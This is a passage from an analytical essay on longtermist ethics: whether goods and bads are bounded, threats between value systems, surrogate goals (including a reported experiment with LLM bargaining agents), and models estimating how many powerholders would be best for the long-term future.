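MacAskill and Assadi argue that there isn't, using a case they call common-sense infernotopia. In it, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone who foresees this can do nothing, or she can build a technology with two possible results. Either civilisation ends painlessly before the suffering begins, or the same hell develops with ten times as many beings.

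If the smaller hell were already close to a lower limit, the larger one would be hardly any worse. If it were only 1% worse, for example, she should build the technology for a 1% chance of the painless end. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad. The chance of a painless end would then have to be above 90% for building the technology to be worthwhile. (The essay says this chance must be below 10%, which appears to be a slip.) They add that, however bad a hell is, it seems someone could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

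When people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, it is usually because they underestimate how much numbers matter. Correcting that mistake would make the larger hell seem even worse.

If goodness is limited but badness is not, even a tiny chance of an extremely bad future can outweigh all the good that humanity might achieve. Suppose a common-sense utopia, which needs only one star system, is close to the best possible future. With 10²² star systems available, a cosmos designed to be as bad as possible would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the probability of such a cosmos is above one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value. MacAskill and Assadi see this as a reason against using views with an upper limit on goodness to defend Dichotomy, the claim that the future will almost certainly be either superb or close to worthless.

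The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether to divide the future. If goods level off quickly and badness is linear, the single-view future is worth (1 − *h*) − *wh* on average and the divided future is worth 1 − *wh*. The divided future is better by *h*, however large *w* is. An enormous *w* makes both futures dreadful, and the number of shares can't change that unless it also changes how much of the cosmos goes to evil. Someone who thinks *w* is enormous should care much more about keeping cruel groups from getting any share than about how many shares there are.

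Division helps a great deal if badness grows faster than resources. For example, if badness grows with the square of its share of resources, *h* is 0.01 and *w* is 100, the single-view future has an expected value of −0.01 and the divided future about 0.98. Someone might accept this premise if they thought a terrible future was much worse when nobody outside it could object or help. The infernotopia argument suggests only that badness grows in proportion to scale.

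### Threats between value systems

In these calculations, groups do evil for their own reasons, and evil is no more common in a divided future than in a single-view one. Threats, however, are more likely in a divided future, because a sole ruler of the cosmos has nobody to threaten, except perhaps aliens. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

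Alice could carry out her threat by breeding and mistreating the animals entirely inside her own territory. The harm would stay within her share, but Bob could still lose much of his because of the threat. If star systems are easy to defend, he still wouldn't be protected from the threat, and he couldn't rescue the animals.

Unlike a group that cares only about what happens in its own galaxies, a group that cares about suffering wherever it occurs could not ignore such threats. If the correct view is impartial, its adherents may be among the easiest people to extort. Forethought adds that they may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. If they started with 30% of the cosmos and gave up two-thirds of it in response to threats, the future would achieve 10% of its possible value instead of 30%, assuming value is proportional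 to resources.

Some threats would fail. A group might commit to carrying out a threat to make it believable, then find that its target has committed never to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. If two groups each commit to fight unless they get 60% of a disputed region, at least one must break its commitment or fight.

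Forethought calculates how threats that are carried out might affect the value of the future. If carrying them out uses 1% of all resources and bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and another because they do harm. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The arithmetic is the same as for contained harm with *h* at 0.01, but here the harm exists only because the future is divided, since a good sole ruler would have used those resources well.

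Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values or to stop producing it. Forethought is less concerned about these threats because Alice could usually gain more leverage, for the same sacrifice, by threatening to cause some specific harm.

The next table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. The judgements assume that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

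| Goods on the correct view | Bads on the correct view | Mostly great future? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, counted jointly with bads | Don't weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| Limited, counted jointly with bads | Weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |
| Limited, counted separately from bads | Have a lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely; worth zero at most |
| Limited, counted separately from bads | Have no lower limit, or one much further from zero | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing |
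| Unlimited | Don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain |
| Unlimited | Weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |

The fifth row is uncertain mainly because, even without threats, groups with linear values may find few compromises that suit them all.

Forethought expects that if people could prevent threats, only the linear views would still fall short. This seems too hopeful for views that count goods and bads separately. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one star system of suffering could be enough to spoil the future, whatever the motive, so groups that caused suffering for reasons other than making threats would still have to stop.

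All these judgements are informal, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the cosmos would be used to carry out threats. Forethought acknowledges it hasn't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Contracts and bans

Groups might protect themselves with enforceable contracts. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad agreements possible, so that groups could trade without trusting one another. Groups could also use such agreements to promise not to make threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that commits to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same commitment, which protects it from cooperating alone. But a group could also bind itself to carry out a threat, so enforceable contracts might make extortion more effective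 if groups made such threats before they had promised not to.

Another option is a law against threats, but Forethought isn't convinced that a law that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Any group that expected to profit from threats would have a reason to reject the law or demand payment for accepting it. The law would also be hard to write. Existing legal systems often treat a threat of violence as a crime, and many recognise that a person can sign a contract under duress. Yet Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. Forethought notes that no legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to find.

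Part of the difficulty is telling extortion from honest trade, as Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the earlier example, a minority paid other groups to treat digital minds better. If those groups had neglected the minds only to save resources, the payments would be a trade that benefits everyone. But another group might see the payments and begin to mistreat minds to get paid too. The two groups might behave identically, so the minority would have to know their motives to decide which to pay.

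A ban on cruelty itself would avoid the question of motive and also reduce the harm that groups do for their own reasons. Tomasik recommends that people who care most about suffering seek a bargain of this kind. They would stop opposing space settlement, and in return the settlers would agree, for example, not to spread wildlife or create simulations that suffer. Tomasik thinks trying to stop settlement has only a tiny chance of success, while a compromise has a better chance of preventing a significant part of the suffering.

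But people disagree about what is cruel or worthless. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. It gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit people from distributing, although a minority values them highly and they arguably do little social harm. A ban on spreading wildlife might prohibit what one group considers the best use of a galaxy. If that group were right, the ban would remove the benefit of giving it a share.

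Whether a strict enforcer would be worthwhile depends heavily on *w*. In another example, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that lowers the value of civilisation by 5%, because it reduces diversity and controls people more tightly. Suppose this government could prevent all threats, and that executed threats would otherwise use 1% of resources. The future would be worth 0.95 with the government and 1 − 0.01(1 + *w*) without it, so the government would be worthwhile only if bads weighed more than four times as much as goods.

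### Making threats harmless

Baumann suggests making executed threats less harmful instead of trying to prevent every threat. An agent would adopt a surrogate goal, something it didn't previously care about, in the hope that threats would target that goal instead. In Baumann's example, the agent starts to care strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere, and if the agent refuses to give in, the only result is a useless piece of platinum. If 1% of the cosmos went to executed threats and *w* were 100, redirecting them all to surrogate goals would raise the value of the future from −0.01 to 0.99.

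A surrogate goal wouldn't prevent extortion from moving resources to ruthless groups, because the agent might still give in. People would also find it hard to acquire such a goal on purpose, though they could give one to an AI system that bargained for them. The threatener would have to believe that the AI really cared about the sphere. And if the new goal made threats less profitable, threateners might punish the group for adopting it by harming the things the group already cared about.

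If many groups adopted surrogate goals, those goals would need to match. Baumann imagines a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If they all adopt different surrogate goals, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against any one surrogate puts pressure on only one person. In a divided future, many groups might care about the same suffering, so a threatener could prefer to threaten to cause real suffering unless those groups had coordinated their surrogate goals. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it harder to choose a surrogate that threateners would accept.

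*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the idea on AI agents built from language models. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business, or to burn $100. The researchers wanted the agent to respond to both threats in the same way.

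Simply instructing the agent to do this worked less well than two other methods. The first was to train the model further on suitable examples. The second used three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and one to have the model answer the rewritten version without seeing the original. Both methods matched the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat about equally well, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects on the agent's other behaviour.

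The experiment tested how the target of a threat responds, not whether a threatener would choose the harmless option. An agent that responds identically to both threats gives the threatener no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to threats of real harm, but this could change its behaviour in undesirable ways if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal.

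Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes could reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. But groups might not adopt them, because AI systems or their human overseers could make incompatible commitments first. Groups that wanted this protection would probably have to arrange it before anyone made binding demands about who gets which galaxies.

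## How many value systems would be best?

Each further value system could bring new insights as well as new threats. The philosopher Amélie Rorty wrote in *Advantages of moral diversity* that people are well served by living among others whose values differ from their own, but that unchecked diversity can lead to disaster. This suggests that some intermediate amount of diversity is best, but leaves the amount open.

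Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, posted in April 2026, estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. The range comes from several simple models, and the article credits MacAskill with the main one. Forethought warns that the results are very sensitive to its guesses. It also suspects that the true optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out how unfair concentrated power is and what kind of people tend to seize it.

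### Four kinds of powerholder

The main model is the auction of space resources described earlier, in which bodhisattvas and rivals bid for distant galaxies. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with societies of diverse, flourishing beings, a goal the model treats as correct. The great majority, whom Forethought calls easygoers, care mainly about the Milky Way. Forethought also adds a fourth kind of powerholder, destroyers, who ruin everything for everyone.

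Leaving destroyers aside for now, if *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals take part, the value of the future is

V = B/(R + B).

Easygoers don't appear in the formula because they don't bid for distant galaxies, which make up nearly all of the cosmos. Bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, so they divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers, and only the bodhisattvas' share is worth anything. Three bodhisattvas and one rival achieve 75% of the possible value, while one bodhisattva and 9,999 easygoers achieve all of it. With no bodhisattvas, the value is about zero.

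Suppose a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* are rivals. A small group will probably contain neither, so each extra powerholder is another chance to include a bodhisattva, which Forethought calls another shot on goal. If *p* and *q* are both one in 10,000, the expected value is 0.01% with one powerholder, 1% with a hundred, 9% with a thousand and 43% with 10,000. It then levels off at the 50% given earlier, because each person who bids for distant galaxies has a probability of p/(p + q) of being a bodhisattva, and so the bodhisattvas' average share is p/(p + q) however many people bid. Further powerholders only reduce the variance.

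In the earlier portfolio model, the number of value systems never affected expected value. Here it does, but only because easygoers give up their claims to distant galaxies. If everyone were either a bodhisattva or a rival, the expected value would be *p* whether there were one powerholder or a million.

Forethought estimates *p* by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those who did would have started with the right intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common, because they also have to care about distant galaxies and have a use for vast resources.

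With a range this wide, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value. Going from 100 to 1,000 helps mainly if between one in 100 and one in 1,000 people are bodhisattvas, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 helps mainly if they are ten times rarer. The gains stop at about 100,000 to a million powerholders, when at least one bodhisattva is likely to be present even at the lowest frequency in the range. They stop much sooner if rivals are common. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, expected value reaches its maximum of only 0.1% with a few dozen powerholders.

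### Adding destroyers

Now suppose that a fraction *d* of people are destroyers, and that a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. Forethought shows the effect on a graph. It gives no formula, but one follows from its assumptions. With *n* powerholders,

EV = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^n − (1 − p − q − d)^n].

The first term in the square brackets is the chance that there are no destroyers. The second is the chance that everyone is an easygoer. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the chance that there are no destroyers and at least one person wants the distant galaxies. Multiplying by the bodhisattvas' average share then gives the expected value.

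When the rates are small, (1 − d)^n is close to e^(−dn), and the same approximation works for the other term. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected value is highest near

n = ln[(p + q + d)/d]/(p + q).

The table applies these formulas with *p* and *q* both at one in 10,000.

| Destroyers | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million |
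|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | almost zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,200 | 0.41 | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 million | 38,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Making destroyers 10,000 times rarer raises the best number of value systems only ninefold, because *d* affects it through a logarithm. The rates of bodhisattvas and rivals matter much more. If destroyers are one in a million, the best number is about 60 when bodhisattvas and rivals each make up a tenth of the population, and about 550,000 when each is one in a million.

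Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that destroyers are between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with each order of magnitude equally likely. It finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. Averaging the formula over the same range, with *p* and *q* fixed at one in 10,000, gives a peak at about 18,000 powerholders, which is close to Forethought's figure given how rough the inputs are.

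The peak is also fairly flat. If one person in a million is a destroyer, having either 10,000 or 100,000 powerholders achieves about nine-tenths of the maximum. But even at the lowest rate in Forethought's range, the world's roughly eight billion people would include about 80 destroyers. If everyone alive were a powerholder and one destroyer were enough to ruin the future, the future would almost certainly be worthless.

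### Goods that everyone values slightly

When most people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas can't achieve much. A large number of powerholders might still help by paying for what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of poverty relief in 1962. Everyone might be willing to contribute, but only if assured that everyone else would too.

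One such good is consensium, from the earlier example of trade between a hundred groups. With more people, the trade can work even if each person values consensium much less. If a million people each value consensium a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves, and they all switch from making simulations to making consensium, the result is a thousand times better by each person's standards.

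More generally, suppose a unit of consensium is worth *m* to each person and a unit of their private good is worth 1. If all *n* people move one unit to consensium, each loses 1 and gains *n* × *m*, so the deal is worthwhile only if

n ≥ 1/m.

Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A thousand powerholders would then have a 50% chance of being enough, and a million would certainly be enough. Forethought doubts that *m* is much lower, because such a weak preference would be hard to distinguish from none. People who cared so little about consensium could probably also find a better deal within a smaller group. If a billion nationalists in a world of ten billion people value their nation's projects a hundred times as much as consensium, they gain ten times more by cooperating with one another than by joining everyone else.

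Forethought suggests in a footnote that adding people can make these narrower deals more attractive. In its example, ten people from ten nations each value copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. They would all choose hedonium, which is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 to each of them. Forethought expects that if a second person from each nation joined, each pair would choose national glory. But hedonium would still be the better deal for all twenty, since it would be worth 2.2 to each person and glory only 1.6. If the ten newcomers instead all came from one nation, its eleven members could get 8.8 each from glory, so the makeup of the added group can matter more than its size.

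Having many powerholders also doesn't help if they can't enforce the deal. Forethought at first hoped that very capable AI would solve this through voluntary contracts, but concluded that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing consensium so that they can avoid paying for it. Social pressure probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund shared goods they have voted for. It warns against a future with millions of independent territories and no one able to collect such taxes.

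This weakens the estimate's support for a divided future. If a million powerholders spent nearly everything on the same consensium, they would in effect share a single value system. Forethought itself worries that they might agree, for example, to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave most of space as a nature reserve.

The result also depends on people's wants being linear. Suppose each person has private wants that absorb 1% of the cosmos and take priority over everything else. A dictator would have 99% left for shared goods, whereas a hundred people acting separately would have nothing left. Other people may spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, regardless of how much those goods achieve. Many donors seem to behave this way today, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If powerholders were like this, their number and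 their ability to cooperate wouldn't affect how much they spent on shared goods.

Even a dictator might choose consensium if they accepted evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this theory, one's own choice is evidence about what similar decision-makers will choose, even in distant civilisations that one can never contact. A dictator who makes simulations of themselves should then expect many others to make simulations that the dictator doesn't value, whereas choosing consensium should lead them to expect the others to make it too. If powerholders reasoned like this, the number of them on Earth would matter much less, but the theory relies on disputed ideas about rational choice and on there being many such decision-makers.

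### Better reflection and rare insights

Powerholders might also improve one another's values by arguing as equals. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, or several ideologically uniform groups instead of one. A coup by an AI company and a government together might therefore be less bad than a coup by either alone. But the benefit depends on powerholders spending time with each other, and they might prefer friends and AI systems that flatter them.

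A larger group is also more likely to include someone who holds a rare view. For example, most members might care mainly about consciousness, while one believes in a quite different good that the others would want to pursue if they knew about it. That member could use AI to develop the best version of the view and then try to persuade the rest.

If champions are very rare, Forethought thinks the insight will probably come instead from powerholders it calls superreflectors, who would tell their AI systems to build the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would do this, so the benefit stops growing at about 10,000 powerholders.

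Finding an insight is easier than getting people to act on it. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may also not persuade them in an afternoon, just as a Sumerian priest might not understand an explanation of online privacy.

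People who advocate for a value system don't necessarily need to own galaxies. Forethought argues that people without power might lack the AI labour to develop their views, might be afraid to press them, and might not be taken seriously. A society could address at least the first of these problems by giving everyone access to capable AI, regardless of who owned the galaxies.

| Effect of adding powerholders | Number at which it levels off or peaks |
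|---|---|
| Disagreement among equals | 10 to 100 |
| Insights from rare views | 10,000 |
| Chance of including a bodhisattva | 100,000 to a million |
| Funding for moral public goods | a million |
| Chance of including a destroyer | 100 million |
| Bodhisattva model with destroyers | 10,000 |

The overall range of 10,000 to a million powerholders is Forethought's judgement based on all these results. The case for an upper limit depends almost entirely on destroyers, because the benefits of adding powerholders stop growing at about a million but don't shrink afterwards. Without destroyers, eight billion powerholders would do as well as a million. Forethought mentions that diversity can also cause conflict and make coordination harder, but doesn't model how those problems grow with the number of powerholders.

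### How the assumptions affect the answer

The model is probably too pessimistic about destroyers. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could ruin everything. The most plausible way would be to act secretly after people had spread through space, but the other powerholders could guard against this by demanding verifiable commitments before anyone left the solar system.

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that destroyers could succeed, and that otherwise they make no difference. With destroyers at one in a million and the other rates at one in 10,000, the best number of powerholders rises from 26,500 to about 38,000. The larger change is that having far too many powerholders would now lose little value. Eight billion would have an expected value of 0.45, against 0.50 at the best number. Having far too few would be much worse, since 25 powerholders would have an expected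 value of only 0.0025.

Some destroyers would also do less than total damage. Forethought counts the "locusts" described earlier as destroyers because they might start a wasteful race for space. Carlsmith's (2025) talk *Can goodness compete?* uses the same image for value systems that might outcompete good ones. A race could waste much of the cosmos and still leave something for the bodhisattvas, so counting it as a total loss makes the best number too low. But the model also counts each powerholder only once. If their descendants could become destroyers too, the danger would grow with time and the best number would be lower.

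The assumption that value is linear probably also makes the estimate too low. With diminishing returns, adding powerholders still helps when there is already one bodhisattva among them. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies, and that bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common. With one bidder for those galaxies the expected value is 0.5, with two it is 0.60, and with ten it is 0.70, close to the limit of 0.71. Getting ten bidders takes about 50,000 powerholders if bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000. But if the correct view is satiable and easygoers already hold it, they will achieve most of the possible value without any bodhisattvas, and the number of powerholders will matter much less.

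The main model could fail altogether if its assumption about easygoers is wrong, and their wants may grow as they reflect and get richer. If nine-tenths of people became rivals, one in 10,000 were bodhisattvas and the rest stayed easygoing, the expected value would be about 0.01% however many powerholders there were. Any remaining case for a large number of powerholders would have to rest on moral public goods and better reflection. Unequal wealth would be a smaller problem. If there were as many bodhisattvas as rivals, but rivals were on average nine times as rich, the limit would fall from 50% to 10%.

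### Powerholders who think alike

Real powerholders may be much more alike than the random people in the model. Suppose they come in groups of a hundred people of the same kind. Ten thousand powerholders then provide only a hundred chances of finding a bodhisattva, and the expected value falls from about 43% to 1%.

Similarity within a group also reduces the danger from destroyers if the group's members are either all destroyers or all harmless. The best number is then 26,500 groups, or 2.65 million people. But people who share a moral outlook may differ in how reckless they are, in which case adding more of them increases the danger without adding much moral diversity. If each person separately has a one-in-a-million chance of being a destroyer, each group has about a one-in-10,000 chance of containing one. The best number then falls to about 5,500 groups, or 550,000 people, and the expected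 value falls from 0.48 to 0.19.

The model also doesn't support dividing the cosmos among tens of thousands of value systems. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 of the 26,500 powerholders, there would on average be between two and three of each, so about five people would own nearly all the distant galaxies. Because the bodhisattvas share a goal, those five people might hold only three or four value systems. The purpose of having so many powerholders is to make it likely that one of the few bidders has the right values.

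Such a future would be a mediocre hedge. It would have about a 7% chance of containing no bodhisattva and a 2.6% chance of containing a destroyer, so it would achieve nothing nearly one time in ten. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid that result would choose about 46,000 powerholders, which would lower the chance to about 5.5%.

The difference between 26,500 and 46,000 is small compared with the difference between either number and the size of a group that might seize power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8%.

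If bodhisattvas are one in 10,000, even 25 people chosen at random would have only a 0.25% chance of including one. With destroyers at one in a million, going from 25 random powerholders to 2,500 would raise the expected value from about 0.25% to 20%, even if any destroyer were certain to succeed. A real group of 25 would probably be more alike than a random one, and the ruthlessness needed to seize power might make bodhisattvas rarer and destroyers more common. Forethought concludes that AI-enabled coups by small groups are especially important to prevent, compared with more diffuse concentrations of power such as rising wealth inequality.
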